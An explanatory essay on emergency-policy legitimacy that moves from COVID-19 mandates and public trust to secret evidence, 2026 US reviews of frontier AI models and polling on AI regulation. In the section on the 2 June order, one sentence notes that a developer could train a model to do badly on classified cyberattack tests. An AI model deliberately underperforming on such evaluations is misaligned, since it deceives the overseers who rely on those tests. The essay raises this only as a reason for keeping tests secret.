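The study's main weakness is that participants answered questions about a vaccine that didn't exist. When governments did use pressure, more people got vaccinated. Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues studied rules that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. In Canadian provinces, weekly first doses rose by more than 60% after provinces announced the rules. By the end of October 2021, the rules had raised the share of eligible people with a first dose by an estimated 8 percentage points in France and 12 in Italy.

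Both findings can be right because the timing was different. Early in 2021, most unvaccinated Germans were not opposed to the vaccine, so a mandate might have deterred people who would soon have got vaccinated anyway. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* reports a third round of the same survey, from May, in which 13.7% of people opposed getting vaccinated voluntarily and 13.3% were undecided. Once the willing majority has been vaccinated, there are fewer potential volunteers for a mandate to deter. A mandate may still do harm later, as Australia's experience with other vaccines suggests.

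### Fatigue, honesty and fairness

Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, led much of the research on how prolonged restrictions affected political attitudes. *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, drew on 49,116 survey responses collected in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. Fatigue, meaning the feeling of being unable to keep up with the restrictions, increased over time and with stricter rules, and decreased when deaths rose. People who grew more fatigued also became more likely to support protests and believe conspiracy theories.

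*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, a second study by the same group (Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen), interviewed the same people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States three times during the first year of the pandemic. When someone felt more burdened by the pandemic, their support for the political system tended to fall. Support for democracy and solidarity between citizens held up. Following the same people over time rules out the explanation that burdened people had always been more distrustful. But losing a job, for example, could have made someone both more burdened and angrier with the government.

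Pandemic fatigue can also fade. In Danish and German data from *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, it rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen by September.

The strongest evidence about communication comes from randomised experiments that Petersen and colleagues published in 2021, with more than 13,000 participants in Denmark and the United States. Participants read descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine, some open about its drawbacks and others vague and reassuring. Openness made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. A government that is honest about bad news may therefore lose some cooperation, but it keeps trust that it may need later.

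*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% thought scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed messages they couldn't understand and 61% blamed missing information. These answers are weaker evidence than the experiments because hesitant people may look for someone to blame.

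Britain provided an unplanned test of how fairness affects trust. On 22 May 2020, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were already regularly surveying tens of thousands of people about the pandemic, found that confidence in the government fell in England immediately after the reports. Scottish and Welsh people's confidence in their own governments did not fall similarly. The rules had not changed, so the likely cause was that one of the people behind them seemed to have ignored them.

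### Findings of the official inquiries

The British inquiry's strongest criticism was of delay. In its second report, its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the UK's four governments had often done "too little, too late" (UK Covid Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025)). Lockdowns saved lives, but they became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. By the time officials first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The report attributes about 23,000 deaths in the first wave to delay (Garden Court North Chambers, *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025)). This figure comes from modelling, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

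If Hallett is right, a government that acts slowly can lose public consent as well as lives. If ministers had acted in February, they might have managed with milder measures. Because they waited, they had to confine the whole population to their homes with almost no warning.

New Zealand moved early, and both of its inquiry reports judged the initial response a success but were more critical of what followed. The first found that some vaccination requirements had covered too many people and "remained in place for too long" (quoted in NZ Herald, *Covid-19 Royal Commission*, 2024). Requirements for some workers were reasonable at first, but the case for them weakened from early 2022, when the Omicron variant took over. The commissioners wrote that mandates "wore away at what had initially been a united wall of public support" (Shepparton News).

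*Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, came from mostly new commissioners with wider terms of reference. They received more than 31,000 submissions and found that some people had lost all faith in government and remained hostile to it. Yet their view of mandates was much the same as the first report's. In extracts collected in *Covid-19 Inquiry*, by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, they call vaccine requirements a valid tool that governments should use "with great care", and say that some came too slowly, some lasted too long and some went too far.

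The commissioners also thought that New Zealand had been slow to change course once new variants made it impossible to eliminate the virus. They recommended that governments present an elimination strategy as temporary from the start, and that something outside the government trigger regular reviews, such as a legal duty to report to Parliament or an independent board. Ministers told them that people needed an end date or some "light at the end of the tunnel", and grew more resistant without one (RNZ). The government has since accepted all 63 recommendations from the two reports in some form, though only 21 in full. Chris Lynch Media's *Government response to Covid19 investigation* reports a promise to let the public see official advice within five days.

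The *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary* (2024), from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reports that public trust rose at first and then declined, partly because of poor communication and inconsistent rules between states. The inquiry's public consultation identified compulsory measures, especially vaccination, as the most damaging to trust. Governments also rarely published the advice behind restrictions or the evidence that they were working, which people took to mean that the government didn't trust them to understand it. Many also felt unable to question policy. In the inquiry's view, this feeling and the mandates helped reduce uptake of other, voluntary vaccines to dangerously low levels.

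People who write to an inquiry often have the strongest grievances, so submissions can't show how common those grievances were. But the complaints in both countries are consistent with the German and Danish research. None of the three inquiries concluded that governments had acted too early in 2020.

### Thirty states that cut health powers

The clearest measured backlash was in American state legislatures. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health powers. By March 2023, the *Washington Post* had counted at least 30, nearly all with Republican legislatures. Some of these laws stop health officials from ordering people to wear masks or from closing schools and churches. Others let legislators cancel health orders or require legislative approval to extend them.

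Not all such laws are harmful. In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. This is close to the first step of Ackerman's escalator, and a legislature planning for emergencies in 2019 might well have chosen it. A law that bans mask orders in every future epidemic is different, because it applies even to a disease far deadlier than COVID-19.

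The count also can't separate anger at the rules from ordinary partisanship. Voters of both parties had lived through lockdowns in spring 2020, but the legislators who cut health powers were mostly Republican. In California, where the rules were among the strictest, opponents forced a recall election against Governor Gavin Newsom in 2021, and he won easily. Emergency measures seem to produce lasting backlash mainly where a political party opposes them.

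### Was dissent shut out?

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the best-known academic case that debate over closures was inadequate. They point out that before 2020, pandemic planners had doubted that closures would work well and warned of their harms. Governments then adopted closures with little discussion of those harms, and universities, journalists and health officials treated people who raised them as irresponsible.

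Macedo and Lee's main example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford proposed letting the virus spread among people at low risk while protecting the old and the sick. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. Macedo and Lee also argue that before vaccines arrived, Democratic-led states, which kept stricter rules for longer, had no lower death rates than Republican-led ones.

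Defenders of the restrictions reply that the scientists who wrote the declaration were hardly silenced, since they had met President Trump's health secretary days before Collins wrote his email, and several governors shared their views. Defenders also argue that the plan didn't explain how to protect older people who lived with younger relatives, and that it would have let millions catch the virus shortly before vaccines became available. They consider the comparison of states weak because the virus reached crowded Democratic states such as New York before any rules could have stopped it. Two of the scientists joined a lawsuit accusing the government of pressing social media companies to suppress their posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that they had the right to seek an order against the government, and it sent the case back to the lower courts without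 deciding whether officials had broken the law.

Macedo and Lee are more persuasive about how officials treated critics than about whether the restrictions worked. Collins could have published a rebuttal without trying to discredit the authors, one of whom, Jay Bhattacharya, took Collins's former job as director of the NIH in 2025. New Zealand's first inquiry report also criticised then prime minister Jacinda Ardern for calling her government a "single source of truth", and the Australian inquiry called for robust public debate. But Hallett's conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved thousands of lives contradicts the view that lockdowns achieved little.

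### Frontier AI is a different kind of emergency

People have compared AI with pandemics for years. In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, considered the hope that gradual AI progress would let governments learn from smaller accidents, notice warning signs and agree on the problem in time. She observed that governments had these advantages with COVID-19 and many still responded badly. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These comparisons concern danger and readiness rather than the effect of emergency rules on trust.

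For public trust, the biggest difference between pandemic rules and AI rules is how many people they affect. Pandemic rules decided whether people could work, go to school or visit a dying parent. A rule that requires a handful of companies to test their models before release barely affects most people's daily lives. Petersen and colleagues measured fatigue that came from having to keep up with restrictions, so AI rules should cause much less of it. The German findings that mandates can reduce people's willingness to comply also apply poorly to AI companies, because companies with shareholders have less public spirit to lose.

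This changes once a model is in use. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order formally bound one company, but it cut off everyone who used Fable 5. The more people depend on a model, the more withdrawing it resembles a pandemic rule. Blocking a model before release is therefore less likely to cause public backlash than recalling it afterwards.

The danger from AI is also harder to see. During the pandemic, governments published death counts every day, and fatigue eased when deaths rose. No such count exists for a catastrophe that AI might cause, so people have less reason to accept even a light burden. Unlike dissenters during the pandemic, sceptics of catastrophic AI risk could hardly complain in September 2026 that they had been shut out, because the best-known of them was the president of the United States.

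### No proof that prevention worked

When prevention works, people see less evidence that it was needed. Germany kept its hospitals from filling up in spring 2020, and the virologist Christian Drosten complained that people then looked at the empty beds and asked why the shops had to close. Voters undervalued prevention before COVID-19 too. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US spending on natural disasters with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage.

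Researchers could not agree on how many deaths the rules had prevented, even with millions of deaths to study. Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated in 2020 that lockdowns and other measures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed other studies in 2022 and concluded that lockdowns in spring 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2%, a figure they later raised to 3.2%. Critics said Flaxman's group had credited government measures with the effects of changes people made on their own, and that Herby's group had left out important studies.

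Still, pandemic researchers could compare countries that had chosen different policies. Baker and colleagues note that places that kept the virus out, including New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan, had few or no excess deaths in the first two years. If a government blocks a dangerous AI model everywhere, no such comparison is possible. If another developer later releases a similar model, people will reasonably conclude that the block was unnecessary if nothing happens, and if something terrible happens, the comparison comes too late to be useful.

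A government that blocks a model therefore can't count on approval afterwards, and has to give its reasons when it acts. It can publish what testers got the model to do, how often they succeeded and what they don't know, so that others can repeat the tests. Petersen's experiments suggest that being frank about weak evidence will reduce support somewhat at first but build trust, and that finding doesn't depend on how many people a rule burdens.

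The Cummings affair is also relevant to AI, because an order against one company looks unfair if a rival is allowed to sell a model with the same abilities. New Zealand's advice is to present a measure as temporary and let someone outside the government trigger its review. This is, if anything, more important for AI. New Zealanders could see when the virus was everywhere and elimination had failed, but the public has no such way to tell when an AI restriction has stopped being useful.

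## Can AI measures be justified to the public when the evidence is classified?

Publishing the evidence for an AI restriction can give attackers the knowledge the restriction was meant to keep from them. A government can still tell the public what kind of danger it fears, who has checked the evidence and when it will release the rest. According to press reports, US officials asked AI companies in late 2026 to stop some of their research and kept even the request secret for months.

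### Reasons that other people can examine

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret plans in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the action. A ruler who means to break treaties whenever it benefits him can't announce this, because nobody would sign a treaty with him. The test is hypothetical, since it requires only that the ruler could announce the principle, not that he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity contrasts Kant with Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought it could be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly.

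In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens should settle basic political questions by giving each other reasons that others could reasonably accept, drawing on common sense and uncontroversial science. A test result that only officials have seen is neither common sense nor uncontroversial science. Rawls applied this demand only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so an order about one AI model might fall outside it, but a general power to shut models down would probably fall within it.

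Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson extended the idea to ordinary policy in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They wanted officials to publish their reasons and the information people need to assess those reasons. Applied strictly, this would rule out any measure based on classified evidence, but they allowed exceptions.

### Public rules for keeping secrets

Thompson (1999) argued in *Democratic Secrecy* that democracy needs publicity, but that some policies voters want would fail if officials disclosed them. He concluded that officials may legitimately keep a policy's details secret if the decision to keep them secret is itself public. Voters can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning the number plates. Officials can also disclose part of a policy now, or all of it later.

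American cryptographers once worked under an arrangement of this kind. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US ones, became alarmed at how much research on cryptography academics were publishing. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, wrote a dissent. Anyone could read the proposal and Davida's dissent, though the agency's reasons for objecting to a particular paper might stay secret.

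Thompson's answer is harder to apply when disclosing that a secret exists would reveal sensitive information. If a government announces that it has told companies to stop studying one type of encryption, rivals learn where to look for a weakness. The government can avoid this by publishing a general rule before anyone finds one. The rule might require companies to report any weakness they discover in widely used encryption to a named office, and allow that office to delay publication for up to a year.

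*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* applies the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a valid order binds people because of who issued it and not because they agree with its content. This might explain how someone could have a duty to obey an order without knowing the evidence for it. But they would still need to know that the order exists and which law allows it.

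### Can anyone check the people who check?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that oversight can solve the problem. He argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that judges usually know too little to challenge officials' claims about secrecy. Legislators can demand to see the evidence, but they may be partisan or too close to the agencies, and because their work is also secret, the public can't tell whether they did it well. Sagar concludes that democracies end up relying on leaks, although leakers have their own motives and sometimes do harm.

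A calculation shows why it matters whether overseers think for themselves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a suspected AI danger is real, and that officials raise the alarm in 90% of cases when a danger is real and 30% when it isn't. The chance that the danger is real, once officials have raised the alarm, is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

Suppose a reviewer, judging independently, confirms 90% of real dangers and 20% of false alarms. If the reviewer agrees with the officials, the chance that the danger is real rises from 43% to 77%. If reviewers only repeat what officials say, the chance stays at 43%, however many reviewers there are.

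### Findings that would help attackers

Security researchers already have a routine for handling dangerous knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker issues a fix, and the finder then publishes the flaw, often after about 90 days. The secrecy is short because a fix usually exists.

When the mathematics of an encryption method has a weakness, users have to replace the whole method. A June 2026 executive order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Attackers can also use such a weakness to read messages sent years ago. The NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Biology raises a similar difficulty, since a full record of a model designing a dangerous virus would be the best evidence against the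 model but would also give readers instructions for designing the virus.

Much research is still safe to publish. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. At the end of November, Anthropic published a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption, after showing it to the government and outside cryptographers.

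Outsiders could test some of these claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the company could send people the code. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. Researchers can supply a proof that a computer verifies, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what the researchers claim.

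A company that had completely broken a digital signature scheme could prove it without revealing its method, by forging signatures on messages that outsiders choose. This wouldn't have worked for the findings that worried the NSA in 2026, because nobody had yet carried out the attacks.

### Classified tests in the order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a public procedure around secret tests. It requires three cabinet departments to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the government helps select the trusted partners who get the model next.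 Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

The order does fairly well by Thompson's standard. Anyone can read who sets the tests, who applies them and how long a review may last. Officials also have good reason to hide the tests themselves, since hackers could use a list of the hacking tasks that most worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The law firm King & Spalding concluded that at least part of the evaluation would take place out of public view, but the government could still safely publish how many models it had tested and how many had crossed the threshold.

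The government also owes people less of an explanation for a voluntary review than for a binding rule, if the review really is voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the review "voluntary in form" but stressed how much official machinery the order creates. Six months later, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's caution. If his account is right, officials were running something close to the licensing system that the order disclaims, and publishing the voluntary policy doesn't justify that system to the public.

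### A request to stop research

The cryptography dispute began in private talks, which VandeHei dates to the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

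Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Its two anonymous sources said the agency was also considering permanent rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive research and let the NSA see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

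The public first received official news on 2 December, when three agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA did not specify which systems were affected, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). It told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not state that anyone had weakened them. The price of bitcoin fell sharply, and security experts had to reassure people that there was no evidence of AI having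 cracked modern encryption, as Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the newest federal encryption standards were unaffected. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They announced no pause, and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*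 (2026).

The request probably passes Kant's test. After newspapers revealed it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to make such decisions, so publicity did not defeat the policy. That also suggests that officials could have disclosed the request earlier, at least in general terms. They had a reason to wait, because other countries would have learned from news of a pause that AI had found something. By 2 December officials were announcing the discoveries themselves, so this reason was much weaker.

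Critics had serious objections to the policy but could raise them only after it leaked. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure but argued that encryption is strong because so many people have openly tried to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many researchers without that commercial interest would agree with her.

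The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging what the public should know, because it reads other countries' messages and can benefit from weaknesses that nobody fixes. Its record is mixed. In the 1970s, IBM protected a new US encryption standard against a code-breaking technique and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders suspected that the unexplained design choices hid a back door, but academics rediscovered the technique around 1990 and found that the design resisted it unusually well. In 2013, however, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in another standard, which NIST, the US standards agency, later withdrew. In both cases, people waited years to learn whether they should have trusted the agency.

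### Iraq, TikTok and Ukraine

Before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons in under three weeks. It recorded serious disagreements. State Department analysts saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The CIA then published a shorter paper that left out much of the dissent and many phrases marking claims as uncertain. Members of Congress could read the full classified estimate, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

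Secrecy hid the doubts from the public, but it doesn't explain why legislators ignored them. Giving members of Congress access to classified AI test results would do little good if they didn't read the results either.

The TikTok law of 2024 rested on a more limited claim, that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or manipulate what they saw. Members introduced the bill on 5 March, and a House committee approved it by 50 votes to 0 on 7 March, the same day as a classified briefing. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said she had heard nothing unique to TikTok. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who found their own briefing alarming, asked the government to declassify the evidence, without which voters could not tell who was right.

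President Biden signed the TikTok law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The justices relied only on public evidence and declined to consider the classified material, so the government had reasons it could state openly. But those reasons hadn't won over the public. Pew found that support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. On his first day in office, President Trump ordered officials not to enforce the law, and he kept extending the delay until TikTok's owner completed a deal for its US business a year later. Trump had political reasons for this, including TikTok's popularity with young voters. Secrecy probably made it easier, because few voters had seen the evidence he was setting aside.

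Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments released intelligence unusually quickly. From December 2021 they described Russian troop numbers and invasion plans, and they later accused Russia of preparing a fake video as a pretext. When a State Department spokesman refused to show evidence for the video, a reporter objected that his statement wasn't evidence. Many people remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq, and even some allied intelligence services doubted that Russia would invade. The disclosures didn't prevent the war, but the invasion on 24 February confirmed the main warning.

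In that case, officials could protect their sources because events would soon confirm or refute their claims, and commercial satellites already showed the troops. When an AI restriction works, the public sees no comparable evidence. But the government could still make predictions that outsiders can check. For example, if it holds back a model because no public system has the same dangerous ability, it could publish how soon it expects competitors to develop that ability.

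### People overrate secret information

People may believe officials who cite secret evidence more than they should. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd of the University of Colorado, reports three experiments on this. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending which foreign political candidates to support. In the second, people rated government documents as higher quality when the researchers described them as secret.

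The researchers used two real 1995 policy papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, Van Boven and Judd added that people also thought decisions were wiser when the same information behind them was labeled secret.

These experiments concerned foreign policy, and nobody in them had to give anything up. A company that loses a product or a user who loses access may be harder to persuade. But the results suggest that a government can gain support just by mentioning classified evidence, whether or not the evidence is good. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) also argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise public support for the use of force, because people infer that the policy will succeed. Unnamed officials also supplied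 much of the case for the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, after a letter that gave no details of the danger.

People care why a government keeps secrets. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment that gave people different justifications for secret talks. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made agreement more likely. They were less tolerant of secrecy meant to avoid criticism at home. The NSA's wish to protect encryption is the kind of reason they accepted more readily. An administration that had promised light regulation might also want to avoid criticism for rejecting models in private, although nobody has shown that this was its motive.

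### Remedies for secrecy

Governments have tried several ways of keeping secret evidence honest.

| Remedy | Who sees the full evidence | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Officials | A shorter account | Officials choose what to leave out |
| Cleared legislators | A few elected members | Their word that the evidence is sound | They may not understand it and can't discuss it |
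| Security-cleared advocate | A specialist who argues against the government | A decision that someone has contested | The advocate can't discuss the evidence with the people affected |
| Delayed release | Officials first, then everyone | The evidence itself | It comes after the decision |
| Public assessment | Everyone | An independent review of published research | It can't use classified findings |

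Summaries are quick, and courts sometimes require something similar. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The same principle would help an AI developer whose model the government blocks. The Iraq paper shows that a summary also needs to include any dissent among the government's own experts and say honestly how sure they are.

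Legislators with access to classified information have democratic authority but often lack expertise. After a 2003 briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he couldn't consult his staff or outside experts. An AI finding could be even harder to judge, so these legislators would need technical staff with security clearances.

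Britain has used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s to challenge secret evidence in immigration and terrorism cases. Once they have seen the evidence, they usually can't speak to the person they represent without permission. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that this could be fair only if the person knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. AI changes who needs such an advocate. In the cryptography dispute, the companies had made the discoveries themselves and knew at least as much as the NSA. Banks, hospitals and others who depend on encryption were missing from the talks, as were independent cryptographers. An advocate for them could have questioned whether the warning needed to be so vague.

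Delayed disclosure works best when somebody fixes the date in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move all their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, and the government could promise to publish its request and its reasons by then. The attack methods might have to stay secret for longer, because adversaries could use them to read old messages they have stored. But long secrecy may protect little, since others can discover the same methods independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published four years later as RSA. GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997.

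Public assessments give people something to compare secret claims with. On 3 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it had examined Anthropic's published research and was still confident in its new encryption standards, a judgement that outside cryptographers could test. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, provides a public assessment of AI risks in general. About 100 experts work on it, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations. Readers can't use it to confirm a classified finding, but knowing what public models can already do helps them judge whether an official's warning is plausible. Its second edition came out in February 2026, months before the companies' cryptography findings alarmed the NSA, so a yearly report also needs quick updates between editions.

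## Does majority support in polls give a democratic mandate for AI regulation?

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and larger majorities want safety rules. This public support gives Congress a good reason to legislate, but it doesn't authorise anyone to act in Congress's place, and it leaves open most questions about what a law should contain.

### What pollsters asked

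The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

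Pew had found nearly the same thing in a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly", 19% thought the pace about right and 2% chose "too slowly". Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. The share worried about speed hardly differs between the two polls, so most of the unsure people would probably have chosen "about right" or "too slowly" if pressed.

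Two surveys found majority support for AI regulation even when the question mentioned a drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked whether the government should keep its safety and data security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when warned that the United States might lose its lead to China.

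These questions are better, but the sacrifices in them are fairly small. Slower development is no great loss to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, and slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents thought competing with China was highly important. Gallup's wording also combines AI safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen medical records gives the same answer as someone worried about extinction. A harder question would include a loss that respondents would feel themselves, such as a new medicine arriving years later.

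### What a mandate would require

A mandate is authority from voters to carry out a particular policy. To give one, voters would need a choice between stated options and some knowledge of what was at stake. They would also have to give that authority to somebody.

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that even presidential elections give a mandate for particular policies. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), he argued that a vote for a candidate shows only that the voter preferred that candidate to the others, not why. After Ronald Reagan won just under 51% of the vote in 1980, his supporters claimed a mandate for his programme, though many people had voted mainly to get rid of Jimmy Carter. Dahl thought no elected leader had a special right to say what an election meant.

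Dahl had shown in an earlier book, *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), that a candidate can win easily with policies that most voters reject. Suppose 100 people vote, and a candidate has positions on AI, taxes and immigration. Twenty voters agree with her only on AI, twenty only on taxes and twenty only on immigration, and each group votes on that issue alone. The other forty disagree with her on all three. She wins by 60 votes to 40, although 80 voters oppose each of her policies.

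Polls can fill part of this gap, because a pollster can ask about one policy at a time. Dahl himself thought only surveys could show what voters had wanted. But unlike an election, a poll doesn't put a particular person in office with legal powers. Americans also disagree about who should have those powers. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

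Companies are no more trusted. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that they have less confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. A president who cited the 64% to justify unilateral executive action would be claiming trust that most of those people don't have in him.

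### Do people hold the opinions they give?

It is harder to establish that respondents know the stakes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a small group seemed to have firm views and everyone else seemed to answer more or less at random.

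A simple calculation shows what this could do to a poll. Suppose 40% of adults have a settled view on an AI safety law and four in five of them favour it, while the other 60% pick yes or no by chance. The poll will find:

(0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 62% in favour

Only 32% of adults have a settled view in favour of the law, so a politician who counted on 62% would have about half the support they expected. But random answers also pull the poll result towards 50%. Among people with settled views, 80% support the law, a much larger majority than the poll's 62%.

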